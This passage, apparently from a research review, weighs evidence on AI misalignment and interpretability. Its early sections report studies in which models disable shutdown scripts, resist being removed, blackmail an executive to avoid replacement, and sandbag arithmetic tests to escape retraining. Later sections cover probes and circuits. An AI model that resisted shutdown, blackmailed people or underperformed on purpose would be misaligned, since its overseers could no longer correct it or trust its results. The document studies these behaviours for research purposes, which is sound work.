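A Palisade researcher later replied that the two groups largely agreed, since Palisade had never claimed that the models wanted to survive and also thought the resistance came mostly from a drive to complete tasks. But Palisade had found that giving the shutdown explicit priority did not stop the resistance in every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives figures from Palisade's later paper for xAI's Grok 4, which still avoided shutdown in 67% of runs after one attempt at clarification and in 2% under the strongest wording. It suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models are better read as evidence against widespread resistance.

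The wording of the clarification matters a lot. One commenter on Palisade's post rewrote the prompt to resemble the graded exercises used in training, with points for finishing the task or, after a shutdown notice, for allowing the shutdown. Neither o3 nor o4-mini avoided shutdown in 100 runs, and codex-mini did so once. With an added line much like "you will never run again", the models avoided shutdown in at most two runs per 100. The commenter had tuned the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so only the o3 result comes from a model not used for tuning.

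Some people find it alarming even if the models resist shutdown only to finish a task. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one critic argued that the models were following this logic and that clear instructions had merely outweighed it. Nanda distinguished resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task from a general tendency toward self-preservation. He considered the first much easier to control because developers can tell the model what takes priority.

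They disagree more about which behavior is dangerous than about what happened. Both could accept that some models disable a shutdown mechanism when it would interrupt their task and when nothing clearly gives the shutdown priority.

### Threatening something other than the agent

Another control is to threaten something other than the AI. *SurvAIval* (2026) tests agents that use tools over many steps. Agents acted against a cost cut in 51% of cases when it would have removed the agent itself, and in 64% when it would have removed an ordinary tool. In the ordinary-tool cases, no agent mentioned its own fate. Resisting the cut is therefore not by itself evidence of self-preservation.

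In another test, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Most of the resistance in the second case seems to have been about preserving the notes.

Some of the evidence still points to self-preservation. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the episodes with resistance, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but *SurvAIval* also reports matched pairs of scenarios in which agents sometimes acted against a change because it affected them.

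Good results on shutdown tests also have limits. *ShutdownMod* (2026) measures whether agents pursuing goals given in the prompt comply with a shutdown request once it arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. The test also doesn't cover goals that a model might have acquired in training.

### Designing tests of motive

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026), whom Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised, built more than 20 environments for practicing this kind of investigation and drew five principles from the work.

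| Principle | An environment that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The cause should be uncertain | A math tutor is told not to reveal an answer and refuses to reveal it |
| The behavior should be surprising | A model discloses a company's surveillance work to investors, as its training in honesty would predict |
| The user's intent should be clear | Palisade's original shutdown task |
| Nothing should nudge the model toward the behavior | A note from a "previous instance" tells the model to leave a file out of its report, and why |
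| The situation should be realistic | The code of a guessing game reveals where the answer is stored, as in a hacking puzzle |

The first two principles make an environment worth investigating. The other three matter more for checking a description, because they rule out mundane explanations before anyone proposes an alarming one. All five are hard to satisfy at once. Kroiz and Singh report that current models are generally not misaligned enough to show alarming behavior consistently unless the environment is somewhat contrived, although they do see models cheat and deceive in realistic coding tasks.

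### Was o3 confused?

One environment tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model reads in a documentation file that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, developers will not deploy it and will remove its arithmetic knowledge. DeepSeek R1 can score near 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looks like an attempt to protect itself.

R1's reasoning suggested another explanation. The prompt included the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", and according to the file, high scorers would not be. R1 often concluded that the user wanted a low score. Kroiz and Singh tried two ways of removing this confusion without telling the model to do its best. Both deleted the sentence about deployment. The first also lengthened the file and marked the consequences as a note for developers that models should ignore. The second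 moved the consequences to a change log, with an explanation that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. R1's sandbagging rate fell to 6.5% with the first and 4.2% with the second. The same changes reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero, and Kroiz and Singh concluded that confusion fully explained both models' behavior.

A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, disagreed. That study had concluded that o3 was at least partly avoiding the consequences of a high score, because it sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge but not when the consequence was irrelevant. Singh's side replied that the sentence about deployment could also explain this pattern, because it conflicts only with consequences that concern deployment, and asked for results without that sentence.

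The researcher then posted results from 200 runs per condition, including these. The gap is how much accuracy fell when a high score would bring the stated consequence.

| Prompt | Consequence of a high score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No deployment, and loss of the knowledge | 10.6 (p < 0.001) |
| States that the test measures capability | No deployment, and loss of the knowledge | 9.9 (p < 0.01) |
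| Also asks for maximum performance | No deployment | 5.1 (p < 0.05) |
| Also asks for maximum performance | Loss of the knowledge | 14.4 (p < 0.05) |
| Seven different prompts | A spreadsheet update, lost points, or more or less regulation | None significant |

The alarming explanation held up under this control. None of the first four rows used the sentence that had supposedly confused o3, and the prompt in the third and fourth rows asked o3 for its best performance. Singh's side accepted that the data resolved their objection and said they regretted the wording of their conclusion. The evidence is weakened because the researcher tested many combinations and posted only some of the significant ones, and the two results at p < 0.05 would be weak on their own. But chance does not easily explain why the effect appeared with several prompts and never with the irrelevant consequences.

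The two sets of results are compatible. Confusion may account for most of o3's sandbagging in one environment, while a smaller tendency to avoid the consequences appears in others. The documentation files also differed. The later data contradict only the claim that confusion explains everything o3 did in such tests.

The sides still disagree about what it means when a changed prompt removes a behavior. The critic argued that some change will almost always do so, even in a model that researchers have deliberately trained to sandbag. The defenders answered that they had not searched for such a change. They had designed both interventions to target confusion, developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment. That is a fair reply, but the interventions could have worked for another reason. A model might take "models ignore" as an instruction to disregard the consequences, which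 would stop it from sandbagging whether or not it had been confused.

### Three levels of evidence

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often publish a different kind of claim from the one they demonstrated. They distinguish three levels of evidence.

- **Behavioral:** the model does something at a measured rate, in a stated setting and by a stated method of scoring.
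- **Functional:** the behavior reliably has a harmful effect in plausible conditions of use, such as misleading people.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** a particular factor causes the behavior, as shown by interventions that also test other explanations.

The level of evidence a study needs depends on its claim, and not every study has to go through the levels in order. The cause at the third level can be a prompt condition or a component inside the model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda never examined Gemini's activations, but their experiments still support a causal claim about instructions. Palisade's 79 runs out of 100 are behavioral evidence, which justifies monitoring and further study but does not establish a motive.

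Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Gupta and colleagues also measured how often misaligned answers appear without harmful data, by training Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological text, 4.5% did. Researchers who found a rate of 6% after harmful training would need this baseline before they could attribute the result to the harm in the data. The rate also depended on the scoring, ranging from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cutoffs.

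### A review of the evidence for loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard to 19 studies. They chose eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the researchers rated whether each study measured the property it named, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the test.

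They judge the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Four were rated weakly plausible, two were too flawed to provide much evidence, and one was evidence against it. No study of any property got the top rating for whether its results hold outside the test.

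Only two of the studies concerned self-preservation. In one, from Anthropic, models faced replacement and could blackmail an executive to prevent it. Uuk and colleagues object that the scenario made harmful action the only way to preserve the model's goal, and that some models reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own. Anthropic had tested part of this objection and found that most models still blackmailed the executive when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would pursue the same ends. Removing the conflict had eliminated resistance in the shutdown task, but not here. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

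The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so its ratings are a poor guide to current systems. For example, it rates the evidence for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, as weakly negative. It also favored influential studies, so it probably overrepresents striking positive results. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, so weak evidence should prompt more investigation rather than dismissal.

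### How a wrong description misdirects the search

Suppose researchers look for the mechanism behind shutdown resistance by comparing Gemini's activations in runs where it resists with runs where it complies, and they find a set of components whose removal stops the resistance. If they have called the behavior self-preservation, they will probably describe the components that way too. But the components might represent which instruction takes priority, or whether the scenario is a puzzle. Ablation would not reveal the mistake, because removing components that represent any of these things could stop the resistance.

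If these components are misnamed, a safety monitor built on them could raise an alarm whenever a user gives conflicting instructions and miss a model that is protecting itself under clear instructions. Researchers could test the components on a case like the one in *SurvAIval*, where a cost cut removes an ordinary tool. If the components are just as active there, they do not specifically track a threat to the model.

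This problem has already appeared with deception probes. Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes on honest text that resembled deception, such as obvious sarcasm and requests to recite or translate someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged it as deceptive. They seem to respond partly to falsehood or to the subject of deception, so a researcher who traced their signal through the network might explain how the model represents those things instead of how it deceives.

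Describing the behavior more narrowly avoids much of the trouble. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) changes a small model's activations to make it choose "stop" over "keep" in invented shutdown scenarios. It treats "keep" as a response that resembles self-preservation and does not infer a motive from it. Researchers can therefore test whether the intervention changes the choice without knowing why the model makes it.

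### When a mundane explanation is accepted too easily

Confusion can explain almost any strange behavior, so researchers should test that explanation as strictly as the alarming one. In the sandbagging environment, Singh and Kroiz also told R1 directly that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. It still sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs (35%). In some of these runs, R1 acknowledged the statement and then reasoned that it had to avoid a high score to be deployed. Singh and Kroiz concluded that R1 had given the documentation more weight than the clarification. They may be right, but we would also expect this reasoning from a model that wanted to be deployed.

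Reading a model's reasoning does not settle such cases, since a model can convince itself that the user wanted the bad behavior. The o3 critic warned that developers already tend to assume a model was confused, and that future models may benefit from this assumption. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a later paper on diagnosing motives in six environments, uses written reasoning to generate hypotheses and tests them by changing the environment. Because nobody knows the true motive, it relies on agreement between independent experiments. The paper could not fully rule out that one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, believed its shortcuts went against the user's wishes.

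The number of prompts researchers try affects what they can conclude. If they try hundreds until a model misbehaves, they learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use. They also learn little about why it misbehaved if they try hundreds until it stops. Palisade's researcher wrote that they had found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt, which readers could not have known from the result alone.

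A behavior with a mundane cause can also do serious harm. Rajamanoharan and Nanda consider shutdown resistance a real accident risk, because users cannot foresee every conflict between their instructions. Gupta and colleagues accept that preliminary evidence can justify precautions when missing a danger would be very harmful. If an agent disables its shutdown script, developers can restrict it before anyone knows why it did so. But they need the right explanation to choose a lasting remedy, because clearer instructions would help a confused model but might only hide the problem in one that was avoiding the consequences of shutdown.

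## When is it reasonable to look inside before the behavior is established?

Researchers who insist on demonstrating a behavior before looking inside a model may miss information that the model holds but its answers do not reflect. They may also miss a mechanism that forms during training before the behavior appears. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### Probes that beat the model's own verdicts

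In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk compared four ways of getting a judgment from the same model. They used six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from their main test. For each method, they measured how often it rated the vulnerable version riskier than the patched one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

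| Method | Source of the judgment | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Generated verdict | The model's written verdict, with a tie counting as half | 50–57% |
| Prompted logit | The model's preference for "yes" over "no" when asked about a vulnerability | 45–55% |
| Activation oracle | An add-on trained to answer questions about the model's activations | 43–52% |
| Probe | A linear classifier trained on the model's activations | 81–82% |

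The probe had an advantage over the other methods because it learned from the labels of other pairs. It could also exploit length. The patched version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always picking the shorter function as vulnerable scores about 90%, higher than any probe.

Their best evidence that the activations contain more than word counts comes from the 564 pairs of nearly equal length, where the median probe got 78% and the word-frequency classifier got 64%.

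However, length still helps identify the vulnerable version after matching. Only 125 of the 1,000 pairs have a longer vulnerable version, so the patched version must be longer in at least 439 of the 564 matched pairs. Picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would therefore be correct for at least 78% of the matched pairs, as much as the median probe. The paper's abstract gives 50% for length on these pairs, which does not fit the paper's counts.

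The 125 pairs where the patch removed code are more informative. Picking the shorter function gets all of them wrong, but the median probe gets 55% right, so the probes do not rely on length alone. That is still close to chance, probably because the probes respond mainly to code that patches add.

Cichoń and Dmitruk did not train a probe on matched pairs only, or on a network with random weights, where a probe can still succeed. They also did not test whether the models use the signal. They conclude only that the activations contain a signal that correlates with the labels but does not show up in the verdicts.

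*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* reports an even higher figure for pairs, using eight models and different data. The researchers averaged the activations for vulnerable functions and for patched ones, and took the direction from the patched average to the vulnerable one. In 87% to 88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction. A direction learned from one family of flaws also ordered 84% of pairs from other families correctly, on average.

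That transfer could mean that the models represent vulnerability in general, or that the direction separates code before an edit from code after it, whatever the edit was for. The paper acknowledges the second possibility and notes that testing it would require comparable pairs from ordinary edits, such as refactoring. Its conclusion still states that the models "understand vulnerability", which the evidence does not establish.

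### Answers lost at the last step

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a much larger gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. The researchers asked models about cause and effect in invented worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time on every model, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. The gap persisted across models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

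A gap like this can have a simple cause. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion followed from the premises. In half of the problems, the conclusion followed. In the other half, one element of the conclusion had been changed so that it no longer did. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

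A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, on forms of argument it had not seen in training. But the model's outputs contained most of the same information. The model always wrote "yes" because its logit for "yes" was always higher than its logit for "no", but the difference was larger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. When the researchers moved the cutoff for this difference from zero to a value fitted on other forms of argument, accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

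The model therefore did have a behavior, and the researchers could measure it without a probe by using the logits instead of the written word, as Wang and colleagues did in scoring the name task. Someone who suspects hidden knowledge should try this first, because it is easier than a probe and needs no access to the activations.

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to separate three cases in which the written answers are at chance.

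| Ranking by output logits | Ranking by probe | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The information reaches the output, but the cutoff is wrong |
| Near chance | Good | The information is present but does not reach the output |
| Near chance | Near chance | The probe finds no information to recover |

The third case comes from a task where the model had to work out where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid. Accuracy was 54% from the logits and 58% from the probe.

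The vulnerability pairs look like the second case, because the prompted logit is at chance and the probe is well above it. But that diagnosis assumes the probe detects the property in question, and a probe that responds to added code would give the same pattern. Villuri and colleagues encountered a similar problem when models wrote out their conclusions. On a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than probes did.

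They also found that some of their probe's success on the logic problems came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe given no premises still got 82%. The best evidence for real use of the premises comes from conclusions where two things had swapped roles. The probe got 92% on those with the premises and 59% without them.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Researchers can answer this by changing the signal and observing the output. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, did so with two models that judged whether a program solves a given problem. They patched activity from a second program's run into a first program's run, but replaced only part of the internal state:

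new state = first state + P(second state − first state)

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace, a small set of the directions in the model's activations. The researchers trained the subspace so that the swap would make the first run end with the second run's verdict, reversing the first verdict if the two differed and leaving it unchanged if they agreed.

A successful swap shows that the subspace can control the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. Campos and colleagues warn that the model may still not represent the judgment there, because an artificial change can act through pathways the model does not normally use. They therefore compare the learned subspace with random ones of the same size.

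This test would reveal little on the vulnerability pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave both versions the same verdict in 93% of pairs, so replacing its entire internal state for the vulnerable version with its state for the patched one would usually leave the verdict unchanged. Researchers could push the activations further along the probe's direction than real code does, but then they would no longer be testing how the model ordinarily reaches its verdicts.

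Other experiments show that a signal researchers can read inside a model may not be the one that determines the model's answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected a corrupted value, such as one in the wrong unit, that had led a model to a wrong answer. Replacing the value reduced how often the probes fired, from at least 96% of cases to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion.

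*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses probes to find where a model encodes the difference between safe and vulnerable code, and disables attention heads to find which ones cause it to write insecure code. For one type of flaw, probes on 960 separate heads reached at least 65% accuracy, so a successful probe hardly narrows the search for the mechanism.

### A mechanism that forms before the behavior

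The clearest example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), where Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon got these right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

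The finished network adds by rotation, much as on a clock with 113 hours. Starting at 100 and moving 20 hours forward leads to 7. The network represents each number with waves of five frequencies and scores every possible answer c for the inputs a and b by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. If all five terms have equal weight, the right answer 7 scores 5 and its neighbor 8 scores about −2. Several lines of evidence support this account. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved its predictions.

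Nanda and colleagues then applied two progress measures to saved copies of the network from earlier in training. Both use the loss, a number that is lower when the predictions are better.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the rotation method improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples without the five frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memorized answers.

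| Passes through the training data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The rotation mechanism was therefore forming for thousands of passes before the network could add new pairs of numbers. Testing only its answers during that time would have revealed nothing but memorization.

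But the researchers could recognize the unfinished mechanism only because they knew the finished one. The network could have used any of the 56 possible frequencies, so they could not have predicted these five from the task alone. The network's weights also became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly in the last phase. Without the finished network, researchers would have had little reason to measure restricted loss and would have found a fall in it hard to interpret.

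They could not have assumed the algorithm either. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work showing that transformers can learn this task by either of two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza". According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and apply them to earlier stages of training, and grokking is still the most complete demonstration of this approach.

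Nanda and colleagues established the behavior before explaining its mechanism, even though the mechanism formed first in training. They add that their measures are specific to one small task and could not have predicted when the network would generalize. Nobody has a finished algorithm for vulnerability detection to compare with, so a circuit in a model that fails the task can't yet count as an early form of one.

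Barez and colleagues cite an account of grokking in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. The account also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalize or acquire it only partly, and experiments then confirmed both predictions.

### Tracing a planted shortcut

A model that fails a test of detection may be relying on a shortcut, which is also a behavior with a mechanism to explain. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied a shortcut whose effect they could measure. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative and inserted the names of particular actors into about 0.3% of the training reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

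They then swapped the actors' names in the test reviews and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Reviews | "Positive" actor | Original actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered the model's accuracy by 33 points on average. After measuring this drop, the researchers used activation patching to look for the cause. They found three attention heads in the last layers that attended to the names and pushed the output toward one label. Patching the circuit from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of that actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

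Disabling attention heads that strongly favored one label reduced the harm caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with the original actors changed by less than one point. These heads therefore mattered much more for the shortcut than for judging reviews in general. The circuit was incomplete, and Eshuijs and colleagues don't claim that other shortcuts work the same way.

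Researchers could do the same with length in vulnerability detection. Bian and colleagues have measured how added comments change models' rankings, so the next step would be to look for the components responsible. Researchers could also plant a cue of known strength in the training data to check whether their circuit methods find it.

### Can interpretation be a form of evaluation?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that studying a model's internals can itself be a way to evaluate it. Two models may get the same score while one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on new data. If researchers could reliably identify the method, they could repair known errors, detect faulty reasoning behind plausible answers, and predict failures before they occur. Their claims about a model's internals would have to be falsifiable,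 reproducible and predictive.

In one of their examples, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose that all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form could then represent either "doctor" or "man". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, but if it represents "man", the neuron's role in choosing the masculine form is not evidence of bias.

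The training data is consistent with all of these explanations, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor can distinguish them. Interpretation and behavioral testing are hard to separate here because looking at the neuron suggests which sentence to try, and the neuron's activity on that sentence helps correct the description. We still have to check what the model writes in such cases to know whether its translations are biased.

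Lee and colleagues cite Srikanth and Rudinger's work on language inference to show that evaluation alone often can't settle what a model understands. But Srikanth and Rudinger answered their question with a behavioral test that used rewritten sentences and needed no access to the model's internals.

Lee and colleagues also rate four families of current methods against the three proposed standards, and none meets all of them. Probing comes closest, but it clearly passes only on reproducibility. Attention patterns fail all three. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not experimental results, but they are another reason for caution about Gemma's "safety detectors", which Al Atiiq and colleagues identified by how concentrated the heads' attention was. For now, interpretation is more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them.

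### Claims that need no demonstrated behavior

Researchers can reasonably look inside a model at any time to form hypotheses. Some findings are also valid without a demonstrated ability, provided the researchers describe only what they measured.

| Finding | Supported wording | Wording that claims more |
|---|---|---|
| A probe ranks pairs correctly | "A linear probe separates these vulnerable functions from their patched versions" | "The model recognizes vulnerabilities" |
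| Ablating neurons turns "vulnerable" verdicts into "safe" ones | "These neurons push the model toward answering 'vulnerable'" | "These neurons detect flaws" |
| A network's weights follow regular waves | "The network represents its inputs with a few frequencies" | "The network adds by rotation" |

The first claim should also include a trivial classifier's score on the same pairs, since readers might otherwise assume that the probe found the flaw. The second needs a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. All three are better without words such as "knows", "understands" and "detects", which suggest that the model uses the information to do the task.

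*The Knowing-Saying Gap* is a good example of the first kind of claim. It limits its conclusion to "decodability, not causation" and leaves open whether the model uses the signal when it writes its answer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) is similarly careful about models that answer questions about images. Its probes could identify which items belonged to the right solution, but the paper does not treat this as evidence that the models had already solved the task internally.

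Something counts as an early form of a mechanism only if the finished network shows the behavior. Researchers can predict that a model will fail before anyone has seen the failure, but they should specify the inputs on which it will fail so that others can check the prediction.

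## What proof should each kind of claim require?

Researchers who look inside a model only to form hypotheses don't have to prove anything first, but once they publish a claim, the proof should match its strength. For example, a claim that a circuit detects security flaws needs much more evidence than a claim that a model's verdicts beat chance. Several groups have recently proposed standards, each covering a different part of the problem.

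### Five proposals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a reporting procedure for explanations of neural networks. Researchers state which behavior and inputs they are explaining, what form the explanation may take, and how they measure its errors. They report how much error remains in the best explanation, whether others fit equally well, and how much the result varies between samples and analysis choices. They also test the best explanation against null models and list the alternatives they could not rule out. Researchers can skip the paper's mathematical notation, but every study should report null models, uncertainty and scope.

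Cichoń and Dmitruk want studies of paired functions to report all four pair outcomes, the net score, the fixed-rate null model, and an interval computed by resampling the pairs. They advise against publishing a function-level score on its own. They would rank one model above another only if the interval for the difference in their scores on the same pairs excludes zero. Across their six benchmarks, they compared 36 pairs of models with neighboring scores, and only three met this standard.

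Weissberg and colleagues recommend a classifier based on code metrics as a routine sanity check for vulnerability detectors. They also want researchers to judge a model's score relative to its size, since UniXcoder has about 18 times as many parameters as the metrics classifier and scores about the same. Size matters when choosing a tool, but it doesn't affect whether a model has an ability.

The checklist by Gupta and colleagues is for research on deception and other alarming behaviors. Under this checklist, researchers define the behavior in one to three sentences, fix the rule for counting it, and list two to five other explanations. They add controls that resemble the behavior but aren't examples of it. For a causal claim, they also need an intervention, evidence that it affects the target behavior more than related ones, and a prediction that could prove them wrong.

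Hu and colleagues propose five principles for inferring a mechanism:

- Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis.
- Show that the model uses the information it represents.
- Find out what a component does, as well as whether it matters.
- Work out how the components' roles depend on one another.
- Check what stays the same under other conditions, such as a new training run.

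Experiments on zebra finches illustrate the third principle. Suddenly silencing one song region in the brain disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. Sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. Ablating part of a neural network can mislead researchers in the same way.

The proposals all require comparing a result with a rival explanation, such as a random network, a fixed flag rate or a count of local variables. They differ on whether researchers must check the behavior itself.

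| Proposal | Does it require a check on behavior? |
|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | No, only a statement of the behavior and its inputs |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | Yes, against a model that ignores the code |
| Weissberg and colleagues | Yes, against a trivial classifier |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes, including for claims about causes |
| Hu and colleagues | No, only a precise description of the target |

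*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a behavior as a distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts. A researcher could therefore apply the whole procedure to GPT-2 small on addition, which the model almost never gets right, and produce a well-tested explanation of its wrong answers. The explanation might be correct, but calling it an "addition circuit" would mislead readers.

Gupta and colleagues come closest to a full standard, because their checklist requires a claim about causes to also meet the requirements for a claim about behavior. But they wrote the checklist for alarming behaviors, and it does not include checking whether a trivial classifier could match the model's score.

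### How accurate does a model have to be?

Mueller and colleagues require a check on behavior for their MIB benchmark but set no minimum accuracy. The table shows some of the models and tasks they included in their circuit comparison and some they left out. Some models are more accurate when researchers consider only the listed answers than when the model can write anything.

| Model and task | Accuracy, any answer | Accuracy, listed answers only | Included |
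|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 71% | 100% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions | 79% | 79% | Yes |
| Gemma-2 2B, easier science questions | 79% | 79% | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, easier science questions | 73% | 73% | No |
| Gemma-2 2B, harder science questions | 59% | 60% | No |
| GPT-2 small, questions about colors | 6% | 30% | No |

The choices fit a cutoff between 73% and 79% on the listed answers, although that is only an inference from the results. In the benchmark's other track, Gemma answers 65% of the addition examples correctly, and Mueller and colleagues study it only on those.

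The minimum accuracy has to depend on the task's baseline. An accuracy of 73% is far above guessing on questions with four options, but on PrimeVul it is far below the 97.3% that a program gets by always answering "safe".

### A graded standard

The standard below combines parts of these proposals with the checks that exposed problems in vulnerability detection. It does not appear in this form in any of the sources. A claim needs the evidence in its own row and in every row above it.

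| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The model's outputs vary with the label" | A score better than the best constant answer, with an interval that excludes a tie |
| "The model detects X" | A clear lead over trivial classifiers, a check of the labels, and a test on held-out or paired data |
| "This circuit detects X" | Matched controls, ablations of random components, and results on all examples, including those the model got wrong |

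A claim that a model's outputs vary with the label doesn't specify what the model responds to. UniXcoder's predictions on PrimeVul support that claim, but they don't show that UniXcoder detects flaws, because the metrics classifier does about as well.

When researchers check the labels, they should also check whether the input contains enough information to determine the correct label. Outperforming a word-count baseline on BigVul is weak evidence because most of the dataset's "vulnerable" labels are wrong. If researchers can make pairs of inputs that differ mainly in X, those pairs are the better test. Otherwise, they need data from a new source, such as projects that were not in the training set.

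For a claim about a circuit, matched controls are inputs that differ in the property being studied but are alike in length and other obvious cues. The random components used for comparison should match the circuit's components in layer and activity. By this standard, the published circuit in Gemma-2-2b supports a claim about the model's verdicts but not a claim about flaws.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also calls for testing circuits on a model's errors, because an explanation of how a model succeeds may not explain why it fails. If a circuit reproduces the model's correct verdicts but not its mistakes, some other part of the model must contribute to the mistakes, so the circuit doesn't fully explain the behavior.

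Researchers should also test the circuit on new prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which one search method found markedly different circuits for the same behavior when given paraphrased prompts. Lee and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a feature that seemed to represent refusal was found in chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

The method of analysis can matter as much as the prompts. According to *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), the choice of ablation and reported components can change whether two saved versions of a model appear to share a circuit. Repeating the analysis with at least one reasonable alternative would show how much the claim depends on these choices.

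### How many examples are enough?

Suppose that a model's true accuracy on a balanced test is p₁ and guessing gets p₀. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need approximately

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ at 50%, this gives the following sample sizes.

| True accuracy | Examples needed |
|---|---|
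| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. If chance is 50%, a test with 200 functions is therefore large enough to show that a model with 60% accuracy does better than chance, but usually not large enough to show this for a model with 55% accuracy.

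The number of examples needed to detect a five-point lead over a trivial classifier depends on how often exactly one of the two predictors is right. Researchers need about 310 examples if this happens in 10% of cases, 780 if in 25%, and 1,250 if in 40%. These figures assume that both predictors see the same examples.

For pairs, let c be the share of correct pairs and r the share of reversed ones. The net score is c − r, and its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary between samples, is

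√((c + r − (c − r)²) / n)

Opus-4.8 got 17.7% of 1,000 pairs right and reversed 1.9%, so its net score is 0.158. The formula gives a standard error of √((0.196 − 0.025) / 1,000), or about 0.013. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 0.132 to 0.184, so chance does not explain the score.

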